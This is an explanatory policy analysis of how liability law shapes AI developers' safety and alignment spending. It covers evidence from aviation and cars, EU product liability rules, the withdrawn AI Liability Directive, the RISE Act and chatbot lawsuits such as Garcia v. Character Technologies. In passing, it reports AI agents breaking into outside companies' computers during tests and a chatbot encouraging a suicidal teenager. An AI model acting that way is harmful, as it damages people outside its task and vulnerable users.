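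It is less certain which accidents fell and by how much. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell, and the authors acknowledge that the drop was implausibly large. According to Marginal Revolution, the published version found a notable fall in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure, which are the ones pilots can do most to prevent.

The study holds manufacturers' care fixed, so it cannot measure how liability affects that care and does not show that manufacturers' liability makes products more dangerous. Unlike a company that built a plane in 1970, an AI developer can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. If a law ended its liability for older models, the developer might take less care while its customers took more.

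Helland and Tabarrok also warn that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots know a lot about safety. Hospitals that use AI share some of this advantage, but a teenager using a chatbot is much less able to respond, and a stranger whose computers an agent attacks can do almost nothing. The aircraft evidence therefore supports a contributory negligence defence against expert users, but not a limit on developers' liability towards the public.

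Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new small planes by 90%, and that the resulting ageing of the fleet increased the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales one attributes to liability.

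For AI, the equivalent would be businesses that kept using an old model because liability had delayed its replacement, or that switched to a modified open-weight model whose maker nobody could sue. Keeping the old model would reduce safety only if the new one were safer. New planes were generally safer than old ones, but a more capable AI model may also be able to do more harm.

Viscusi cites a broader study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that also links lower liability to fewer deaths. They estimate that state limits on tort claims, such as caps on damages for pain and suffering, prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting deaths on the roads. But their data included deaths that had nothing to do with a product, so the study has much the same weakness as Priest's. Their result is also in the opposite direction to Cohen and Dehejia's, which concerns a single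 activity and a more specific change in liability.

### Why the effect on AI developers is harder to measure

Most of these methods need a group that the change in liability did not affect. Cohen and Dehejia could compare states because a driver in one state has little reason to respond to the law in another. But an AI developer usually sells the same model across the country. If one state made the developer strictly liable and the developer responded with more testing, people in every other state would also benefit, and comparing states would show no effect. Comparing fields has the same problem, because alignment work done for hospitals may also make a coding assistant safer. The more widely a rule's benefits spread, the more such a study would underestimate them.

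Galasso and Luo describe an argument by Helland and colleagues (2018) that shifting liability from doctors to drug companies in a small state can unintentionally increase sales of a potentially harmful drug. If the companies must charge the same price everywhere, the price hardly changes, but the state's doctors have less to fear from prescribing the drug. Similarly, if a small state moved liability from hospitals to AI developers, its hospitals might use AI more, while the developers might do little extra testing for such a small share of their market.

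Catastrophes are even harder to study this way. Helland and Tabarrok had two decades of accidents to work with, and Cohen and Dehejia had tens of thousands of road deaths a year. To learn whether liability prevents AI catastrophes, researchers would have to measure precautions instead, such as how long developers test a model before release and how they respond when it fails a test. Developers would have to disclose this information in a consistent form, starting before any new liability rule took effect.

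## What has the European Union decided?

The European Union (EU) has extended its general product liability law to software, including AI, and has dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI. The extended law is horizontal and lets an injured person sue the developer of a general-purpose model directly. It excludes most harm to businesses, and harm from models that a developer has not yet released. The EU took six years to reach this position, and some members of the European Parliament want to reopen it.

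### Parliament's plan for strict liability

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for a liability regulation covering all AI, and attached its own draft. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, sets out the draft's terms.

The Commission would have kept a list of high-risk AI systems, whose operators would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance. These operators could not have avoided liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted on its own. Their only defence would have been force majeure, an event that nobody could have resisted. For all other AI, courts would have presumed that the operator was at fault, but the operator could have rebutted this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and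 installed every update.

The text defined two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as a hospital, controls how a system is used and benefits from it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. A developer that runs its model for a hospital on its own servers counts as a backend operator, so it might have been strictly liable alongside the hospital, unless product liability law already covered it. A developer that handed over a finished model and gave no further support would not have been strictly liable.

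Parliament's plan would have capped damages at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. These limits applied to each event, regardless of the number of victims. If one operation of a system killed 100 people, their families would have shared €2 million, or €20,000 for each victim. Once the likely claims reached €2 million, the operator would have had no further financial reason to make the accident smaller, as with the American cap for nuclear accidents.

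### The Commission's two proposals

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, laws that member states must write into national law. One revised the product liability directive of 1985. The other, the AI Liability Directive, covered only AI and dealt with claims that someone had been at fault. Neither included Parliament's plan to hold operators strictly liable. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) compares the two proposals, and the table below adds Parliament's plan and the final text of the product directive.

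| | Parliament's plan (2020) | AI Liability Directive (proposed 2022, withdrawn 2025) | Product Liability Directive (adopted 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI | All AI, with extra help for victims of high-risk systems | All products, including software |
| Standard | Strict liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for the rest | Fault, under national law | Defect |
| Who pays | Operators | Developers, professional users or consumers who were at fault | Manufacturers, including makers of components, and some importers and sellers |
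| Harm covered | Death, injury, damage to property, some financial loss | Whatever national law covers | Death, injury, damage to property, loss of private data |
| Cap on damages | €2 million or €1 million per event | Whatever national law sets | None allowed |

The AI Liability Directive would have made existing claims easier to prove, without creating a new right to compensation. It would have done this through disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, which means that the court assumes a causal link unless the defendant disproves it. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes both tools in detail.

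Suppose the patient who received ten times the right dose had sued the model's developer under this directive. The patient would first have asked the developer for evidence, such as its test records. If the developer refused, the patient could have asked a court to order disclosure, with protection for trade secrets, by presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the developer ignored the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. Courts could have made these orders only for systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, a separate EU safety regulation. That category covers AI used in certain listed fields and AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

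The patient would then have had to establish fault. For developers of high-risk systems, fault meant one of five breaches of the AI Act: poor training data, too little transparency, ineffective human oversight, inadequate accuracy or cybersecurity, or failure to correct a known problem. The patient would also have had to show that the model's output, the wrong dose, had caused the injury. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. The developer could still have rebutted this presumption, for example by tracing the error to the hospital's own data.

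The presumption therefore covered only the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the model's output. That link is the hardest for an outsider to prove because it depends on the model's internal workings. The patient still had to prove the rest, unless the developer had defied a disclosure order.

In Shavell's example of an accident that causes harm of 100, a developer facing a negligence rule takes moderate care, which costs 3, only if more than 20% of victims can win their cases. If easier proof had raised that share from 10% to 30%, the expected damages from taking no care would have risen from 1.5 to 4.5, making moderate care worthwhile. The directive could thus have increased spending on the precautions that the AI Act requires. But it kept fault as the basis of liability, so a developer that had met those requirements would have gained nothing from further alignment research.

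### Two critics who wanted strict liability

Hacker called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" because it relied on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He argued that the contrast between a fault-based directive and a strict-liability one was fictional, since a court looking for a defect asks much the same questions as a court looking for fault. He wanted a single regulation, identical in every member state, to replace both directives.

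Hacker's own scheme depends on whether an AI system harms people when it works as intended. A self-driving car or a medical system should not, so he would make liability for high-risk systems of this kind truly strict. A credit-scoring system harms the applicants it rejects even when it works properly. Strict liability would make the lender pay for every rejection, so Hacker would apply only rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation there. He would apply the high-risk rules to general-purpose models only when someone uses them for a high-risk purpose. He would also give firms safe harbours, which protect them from liability if they meet stated conditions, defined in numbers where possible.

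Under this scheme, the developer of a general-purpose model would be strictly liable for a wrong dose or a car crash, but not for harms from most other uses of its model. Hacker's later study for Parliament, published in September 2024, proposed a more horizontal approach. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, the study recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other software, and eventually turning it into a regulation on software liability. The study also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability.

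Bertolini went further in July 2025 and judged the AI Liability Directive worse than no law. He expected judges to struggle to fit European ideas of fault and causation into 27 national systems, and then to go back to national rules that favoured victims more. Since victims would gain little, he thought the directive's main effect would be to discourage the EU from passing anything better. Events have not yet supported this last, political prediction. The Commission dropped the directive more than a year ago and has not proposed a replacement.

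Bertolini would make both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk AI system strictly liable, with force majeure as the main defence. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, he would not cap damages or limit the types of harm covered, and would include damage to the AI system itself. The firm that paid could then recover money from others in the supply chain. Bertolini argues that this firm would be better able than its customers to find the cause, because it would see the same fault several times and could combine the claims into one lawsuit.

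Under the AI Act, the provider is the firm that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. If a software company builds a medication tool on another firm's general-purpose model, the software company is the provider. The model's developer would pay only if the software company recovered money from it, and their contract might prevent that.

### Does Bertolini favour sector rules?

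Bertolini proposed a single rule for all high-risk AI, but his wider work leans towards rules for particular uses. *Artificial Intelligence and civil liability* (Bertolini, 2020), an earlier study for the same committee, argued that regulation should be specific to each technology and tested this approach on four cases. The 2025 study makes a similar case for regulating "class-of-application-by-class-of-application". Bertolini thinks a horizontal regime would burden harmless products and miss the particular dangers of others, whereas a law about one kind of machine can define it precisely and specify who pays. He accepts that passing many laws takes more time and money.

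Even so, he settles for the AI Act's high-risk category, because a different classification for liability would confuse courts and firms. He also has doubts about this category, since two similar industrial robots may be classified differently because only one needs certification by an outside body. He calls his proposal "vertical", and it is in effect a set of sector rules in one statute, since the AI Act's category is mostly a list of fields and products.

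Bertolini would rather leave out some dangerous uses than leave firms unsure whether the rule covers them. This is reasonable for makers of industrial robots, who either fall under the rule or do not. The drawback is greater for general-purpose models, because every omitted use weakens the developer's reason to spend on alignment. Bertolini does not discuss this effect, and his main examples are machines and professional services that each need much safety work of their own.

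His case for strict liability is also more about compensation than prevention. He finds no evidence that European product liability has led firms to invest more in safety, and credits safety regulation and firms' concern for their reputation instead. But few people took claims under the 1985 directive to court. A study for the Commission found only 798 court cases in 25 member states between 2001 and 2016, and claimants won no more than about 60% of those decided under the directive. Their main difficulty was proving the defect and its link to the injury. The count misses settled claims, as Graham's count of American car cases did. If settlements were also rare, the directive may have had little effect on safety because firms seldom had to pay, so its record is weak evidence about a rule that victims could easily use.

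### Why the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive

The directive needed approval from the Council, where national governments vote, and many of them disliked it. Nannini reports that by October 2024 France was arguing that the proposal might "do more harm than good". Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations. Italy and Lithuania were among the countries that had no comparable system for ordering early disclosure. Even governments that supported the aims, such as those of the Netherlands and Sweden, thought the text was too complicated. Czechia pointed out that nobody had cited any court cases in which existing law had failed.

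In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". That same week, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked regulation of AI. Nannini suspects that American pressure played a part, though EU officials denied this. The governments' objections are better documented and came before Vance's speech, so they probably explain more of the decision. The Commission had also begun a wider campaign to simplify EU law.

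Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach" that would benefit only large technology companies. Weeks earlier, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he had been willing to consider dropping the directive if it brought no added value. In April 2025 he and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, complained in a letter to the Commission that negotiators had taken safeguards out of the Act on the understanding that the liability directive would supply them.

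Parliament was divided. In May 2025 its Internal Market Committee rejected the proposed directive by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee decided by a large majority not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reports that centre-right members opposed a lawsuit, while progressive members feared it would weaken another case they were pursuing.

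Voss and Nannini both argue that the withdrawal leaves firms with 27 national systems, which is hardest on small companies. This is a real problem, but the directive would have reduced it only a little, because it left each country's fault rules in place and allowed countries to adopt rules more favourable to claimants. Fragmentation also matters less for safety than for legal bills. A developer that sells one model throughout the EU bases its alignment spending on the total it expects to pay across all countries, so strict rules in some countries and lenient ones in others can lead to the same spending as a moderately strict uniform rule.

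### The new Product Liability Directive

The Commission's other proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantially modified product counts as new. The new directive's preamble includes modifications made through a software update or an AI system's continued learning. A developer that greatly changes an older model after that date would therefore probably bring it under the new rules.

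Member states had two years, until 9 December 2026, to change their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Until a state has done so, people there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but their courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Software is now a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the firm that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. This settles a question that remains open in most American states. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in it. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, so a chatbot's developer might argue that a harmful answer is only information.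 A claimant could reply by citing the preamble, under which a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour is liable for harm that behaviour causes.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product can foreseeably be used, whether it continues to learn, how it interacts with other products and what its intended users need. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse in concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product acceptable by listing its dangers in a warning. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

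Unlike the test that the American *Restatement* adopted in 1998, this one does not require the claimant to describe a safer design at reasonable cost. The developer also cannot escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care. Alignment research can therefore save the developer money even if no court ever sees it, as long as it prevents harm for which the developer would have had to pay. But the developer owes nothing for harm from a model that was as safe as people could expect, and nobody yet knows how safe courts will expect an AI model to be. Bertolini adds that the test concerns safety, not performance, so it may not cover many incidents in which an AI system simply does its job badly.

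To help claimants, the directive includes tools much like those in the withdrawn proposal, and does not restrict them to high-risk AI. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose evidence, and the court can require the defendant to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
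- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

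Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product, but not if it comes from software under their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers remains responsible for how the model changes. In most cases liability ends ten years after the product went on the market.

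The development-risk defence also survives, but in a narrower form for products that the manufacturer still controls. The developer must show that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, either at release or while the developer still controlled the product. A developer that can still update its model may lose the defence if researchers publish a way to find the flaw two years after release. Member states can keep existing laws that remove the defence. They can also remove it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies doing so, so a country could remove it for medical AI alone. In most other respects, they may not make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient. They can still pass liability laws on other grounds, such as strict liability for whoever operates a dangerous technology.

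### What the four victims could claim

The patient who received the wrong dose has a good claim. If a software company built the medication tool, the patient can sue that company, and also the developer of the underlying model if the model was defective. Each may have to pay the full damages. If the hospital built the tool, the hospital may count as the manufacturer and the developer as the maker of a component. Neither the nurse's failure to notice the error nor a contract between the developer and the hospital can reduce what a manufacturer owes the patient. The rule on contracts greatly weakens the disclaimers that keep liability away from developers. The component maker has one special defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions the component maker received.

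The pedestrian can sue both the carmaker and the developer in the same way, although in countries such as Germany a claim against the car's keeper is easier. Bertolini expects most people to sue whichever defendant is easiest to reach, because proving a defect in an automated car could cost more than the compensation for an ordinary accident. Under the directive, an insurer that has compensated the pedestrian can take over the claim. An insurer handles many accidents, so it can better afford to investigate a model that keeps failing. This may be the most practical way to pass the cost of road accidents on to the developer. The car's owner cannot use the directive to recover the cost of the car if the car was the defective product.

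The family of the teenager who used a companion chatbot can claim for the death. A teenager who survived could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for other distress. The court should consider that the intended users include children. If the start-up that sold the chatbot is bankrupt, the family can still sue the model's developer, but would have to show that the model itself was defective, not only the start-up's use of it.

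The company whose computers an AI agent attacked has no claim under the directive, for three reasons. The directive compensates only individuals, not companies. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. And a developer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, which probably rules out claims over agents it was still testing. If an agent already on sale destroyed someone's family photographs, that person could claim for them unless a free backup existed.

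Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are also outside the directive. Someone wrongly refused a job or a loan by an AI system must use other laws. The withdrawn directive would have helped such people, because it supported any fault-based claim that national law allowed, including claims by companies. But it would have done little for the company that was hacked. An agent under test would probably not have counted as high-risk, so no court could have ordered disclosure under it, and the company would have had to prove the developer's fault by itself. The court would have presumed causation only if it found causation excessively difficult for the company to prove.

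If the four uses caused equal amounts of harm, and the victims in the first three always recovered everything, the developer would pay for three-quarters of the harm. In the earlier model of alignment spending, where the best level is 9, it would then spend 7.7. If proof remained difficult and those victims recovered only a third of their losses on average, the developer would pay for a quarter of the harm and spend 4. In this example, the difficulty of proof matters more than the gap for businesses. The gap could matter more if agents came to cause most of the harm, or if preventing attacks by agents needed separate work that other victims' claims would give the developer no reason to do.

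### Liability rules that depend on the AI Act

A liability rule that relies on breaches of the AI Act can have little effect until the Act's duties apply, and the EU has postponed the most relevant ones. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as essential services, law enforcement and border management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Both dates became law in July 2026.

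This delay would have weakened the AI Liability Directive most. Its presumption of causation covered developers of high-risk systems only if they had committed one of the five breaches of the AI Act, and a developer cannot breach duties that don't yet apply. If the directive had survived, someone harmed by a high-risk system in early 2027 could have used little of it except its disclosure rules. Bertolini's second choice, a rule of presumed fault for high-risk AI, has the same weakness because it also takes the standard of care from the Act. His preferred rule of strict liability relies on the Act only to define which systems are high-risk, and legislators could apply that definition before the safety duties begin.

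The Product Liability Directive depends less on the AI Act. Until the Act's duties apply, a patient cannot rely on a breach of them to have a court presume that a medical AI system was defective. The patient can still seek that presumption by pointing to a breach of the rules for medical devices, an obvious malfunction or the difficulty of proof. The Directive's basic test, whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, does not depend on the Act.

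The Act's duties for general-purpose models are already in force. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explained that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Office has since asked several companies about their safety practices. If courts treat these duties as mandatory product safety requirements, a developer that skipped a required safety test could face a presumption that its model was defective, whatever field the harm occurred in. That would give developers a strong reason to run the tests. But the presumption applies only if the duty is meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, and a court might decide that duties aimed at large-scale risks are not meant to prevent harm such as one patient receiving the wrong dose.

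### The debate in October 2026

Parliament debated AI liability again on 22 October 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' computers during tests. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to a phone charger maker, which would have to pay damages if its charger exploded. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

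Van Sparrentak's comparison works better for a new act than for the old directive. From December 2026, the maker of a defective AI system will be liable to injured consumers in much the same way as the maker of a defective charger. The law has no similar remedy for businesses, or for anyone harmed by a model that is still being tested.

As Benifei argued in an interview before the debate, the AI Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims. But a developer has the same reason to avoid a fine as to avoid damages of the same size. The more important difference for safety is that an authority can fine a developer only for breaking a rule, so the Act creates incentives like those of negligence liability.

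Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on postponing the AI Act's duties, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had also said that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. Their argument is stronger for general-purpose models, where the AI Office can now act, than for high-risk systems, where the main duties will not apply for at least another year.

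Kokalari's other objection was that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. A European liability rule would also apply to American developers that sell in Europe, so it would not favour them directly. It could still favour them in practice, because large companies can more easily afford insurance and lawyers. The Product Liability Directive makes one concession to this concern by letting a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product agree not to recover damages from that firm. The victim can still sue either company.

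Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the AI Liability Directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product directive already cover some aspects of liability. Voss now wants an international inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release, incident reporting and liability requirements.

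A narrower rule has some support in the industry. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Such a rule would apply to a dangerous capability rather than a sector, so it could cover attacks on hospitals, banks and software companies. If it also covered testing, it would help the one victim in the four examples who has no claim under the Product Liability Directive.

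## How do sector rules treat AI in cars, medicine and companion chatbots?

The EU's directive lets member states keep separate strict liability laws for people who operate dangerous machines, and a pedestrian injured by an AI-driven car in Germany will usually claim under such a law. Britain has passed a statute for self-driving cars. In medicine, American courts have long divided responsibility for harm between clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers. American states are now writing laws for chatbots. In all three fields, the developer of the underlying model rarely pays the victim first unless it also runs the product, so the effect on alignment depends on how much of the cost others pass back to the developer.

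| Field | Who normally pays first | What the victim must prove | Who may have to repay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in Germany | The keeper's insurer | The car's operation caused the harm | The carmaker, if the car was defective |
| Self-driving cars in Great Britain | The car's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | Anyone else who was liable to the victim |
| Medicine in the United States | The clinician's or hospital's insurer | Someone fell below the professional standard of care | The device maker, if the product was defective |
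| Companion chatbots in the United States | The company that runs the chatbot | Usually carelessness or a defect | The model's developer, if the model was defective |

### Cars

Germany has made the keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable since 1909. The keeper is whoever controls the car's use and pays for its upkeep, usually the owner. Victims do not have to prove that anyone drove badly or that the car had a fault. The keeper has only narrow defences, such as force majeure, and a failure of the car's software does not qualify. Victims who were careless may receive less. Keepers must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

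This rule needed little change for self-driving cars because it never depended on who was driving. In 2017 the legislature doubled the limits on the keeper's liability for accidents that automated driving causes, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. Victims can claim more from anyone at fault.

In Britain, someone injured by an ordinary car must prove that a driver was negligent, but a self-driving car may have no negligent driver. The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* therefore makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The legal scholar James Goudkamp describes this as strict liability for insurers. The rule has applied in England, Wales and Scotland since April 2021.

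The insurer must pay an injured stranger even if the car's owner ignored a safety-critical software update. It can then recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows. An owner hurt in the same accident may receive nothing. The Act also protects people inside the car. Browne Jacobson, a British law firm, notes that it extends compulsory insurance to an injured "driver" who had legitimately handed control to the car, and that ordinary motor insurance need not cover this person.

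Once the insurer has settled with the victim, anyone else who was liable to the victim owes the insurer the same amount. The insurer gets no new grounds for a claim, so to recover from the carmaker it has to show what the pedestrian would have had to show, normally that the car was defective. British product liability law still follows the European directive of 1985, and it is unclear whether software alone counts as a product. This uncertainty hardly matters in a claim against a carmaker, since a car is plainly a product, but it would matter in a claim against the developer of the driving model. German insurers will find it easier to recover their money for cars that go on sale after 9 December 2026, because the new EU directive covers software and provides for disclosure of evidence.

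Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this system of liability and adds regulation. A company, often the manufacturer, must take responsibility for how each authorised type of self-driving car behaves, and the car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The authorities can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime. In 2025 the government said it expected the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

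Insurers can sue carmakers to recover part of the cost of accidents. Suppose a typical accident costs the insurer £20,000 and proving a defect in the driving software costs £200,000. The insurer would not sue over one accident, but it might sue over 50 with the same cause, which together cost it £1 million.

Insurance premiums can also encourage carmakers to improve safety, without anyone having to prove a defect. If owners of one car make claims averaging £300 a year and owners of a rival car make claims averaging £200, insurers that know this will charge the first group about £100 more a year. That comes to £1,000 over ten years, so the first carmaker has to lower its price or make the car safer, which gives it a reason to pay extra for a better driving model. These conditions are close to those under which Hay and Spier found that user liability was enough, because the insurer can pay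 claims and buyers can see the risk in the premium.

Premiums work less well for new technology. An insurer has no claims record for a driving system that has just gone on sale, and a software update can change how a car drives overnight. Until enough accidents have happened, the premium may reflect the car's size and price more than how well its model drives.

### Medicine

American law has no general liability rule for medical AI, so the ordinary liability rules apply. Clinicians are liable for negligence, which courts judge by what a competent member of the profession would have done. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as buying an unsuitable system or failing to train staff to use it. Many doctors are independent contractors, and hospitals are not automatically liable for their mistakes. Courts generally regard hospitals as providing a service, so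 product liability falls on the device maker. But federal law blocks most claims over devices that have gone through full approval, and a maker can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor.

The hospital's insurer will probably pay the patient who received ten times the right dose, because a nurse or pharmacist should have noticed the error. The insurer could ask the software company to contribute, but the company would reply that the staff should have caught the error, and its contract with the hospital might rule out the claim. The model's developer is further removed from the claim and will lose money mainly if hospitals start to choose models that make fewer dosing errors. Galasso and Luo think doctors put similar pressure on device makers.

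Now suppose that the model overlooks a rare drug interaction that few doctors know about. A careful doctor could miss it too, so a negligence claim against the doctor or the hospital would fail. The patient's only real claim would be against the companies that made the tool and the model. Victims therefore depend more on the developer's liability when an error is harder for a professional to notice.

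The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would take away much of that liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors that its AI product makes when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date:

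- A model card, which describes the training data, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards.
- A model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and any guiding document used in training.

The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to explain each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures.

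The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer that released a new version or discovered an important new way the product could fail would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed that deadline, it would lose protection only for later harm caused by the missing update. The bill would override state liability law, except for claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

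The bill defines "error" to include false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Negligence claims are usually about such foreseeable harm, so the bill would remove liability where negligence law now gives developers a reason to take care. A developer that knew its tool sometimes missed drug interactions could describe the problem in its documents, leave it unfixed and remain protected, unless a court found this reckless.

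Senator Lummis argues that professionals should take responsibility for their own advice. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from her office, says that professionals would still have a legal duty to check an AI system's output. The bill could also improve safety by helping hospitals compare models. Hospitals would still be liable for their own negligence, so they would have a reason to read the documents and pay more for a safer model.

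This would not help with errors that careful doctors miss. Suppose, for illustration, that those errors account for 40% of the harm. Nobody would pay for that share, so even if the prices hospitals were willing to pay reflected all the rest, the developer would take account of only 60%. In the earlier model of alignment spending, it would then spend 6.7 instead of 9.

The RISE Act would also apply when lawyers, engineers and financial advisers use AI, but according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025), it would not change liability for other uses such as self-driving vehicles. The developer's protection would depend on whether the user has a professional licence. A developer would be protected if its model gave a doctor a wrong answer about a dose, but not if it gave the same answer to the patient at home.

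The bill has made little progress. It had no co-sponsors in April 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics' record, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. In June it was still with the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Companion chatbots

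Chatbots have no equivalent of the hospital or compulsory motor insurance. Most lawsuits over them rely on general negligence and product liability law, and the first question is whether a chatbot is a product.

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions in the app. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the alleged design defects alone made the harmful conversations possible.

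The distinction between design and expression could matter a great deal for alignment. A missing age check is part of an app's design, and the company that runs the app can add one. But a model's tendency to encourage a suicidal user appears only in what the model writes. If courts treat those words as expression, product liability will give companies much less reason to improve the model than to improve the app around it. A claimant could reply that the tendency comes from training, which is a design choice.

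Garcia also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked before starting the company and later returned. She argued that Google had supplied a component of the product, and the judge allowed that claim to go forward. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats this as one of the three main questions in the case, because it determines whether the developer of a language model can be liable for another company's product. Google denied the claim, and Futurism quotes its spokesperson as saying that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

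The court ruled before hearing any evidence, at a stage when judges assume that the claimant's allegations are true. The case ended in October 2026 after a settlement (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*), so no court decided who was right. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman doubts that such early victories show much about how these cases will end. He thinks that they may offer false hope, but also that a large number of lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

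Several legislatures want to settle the question by statute. In New Jersey, bill A5607 would allow product liability claims over chatbots and regulate their content and data privacy. It is based on the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups. Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later. In early November it was waiting for the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

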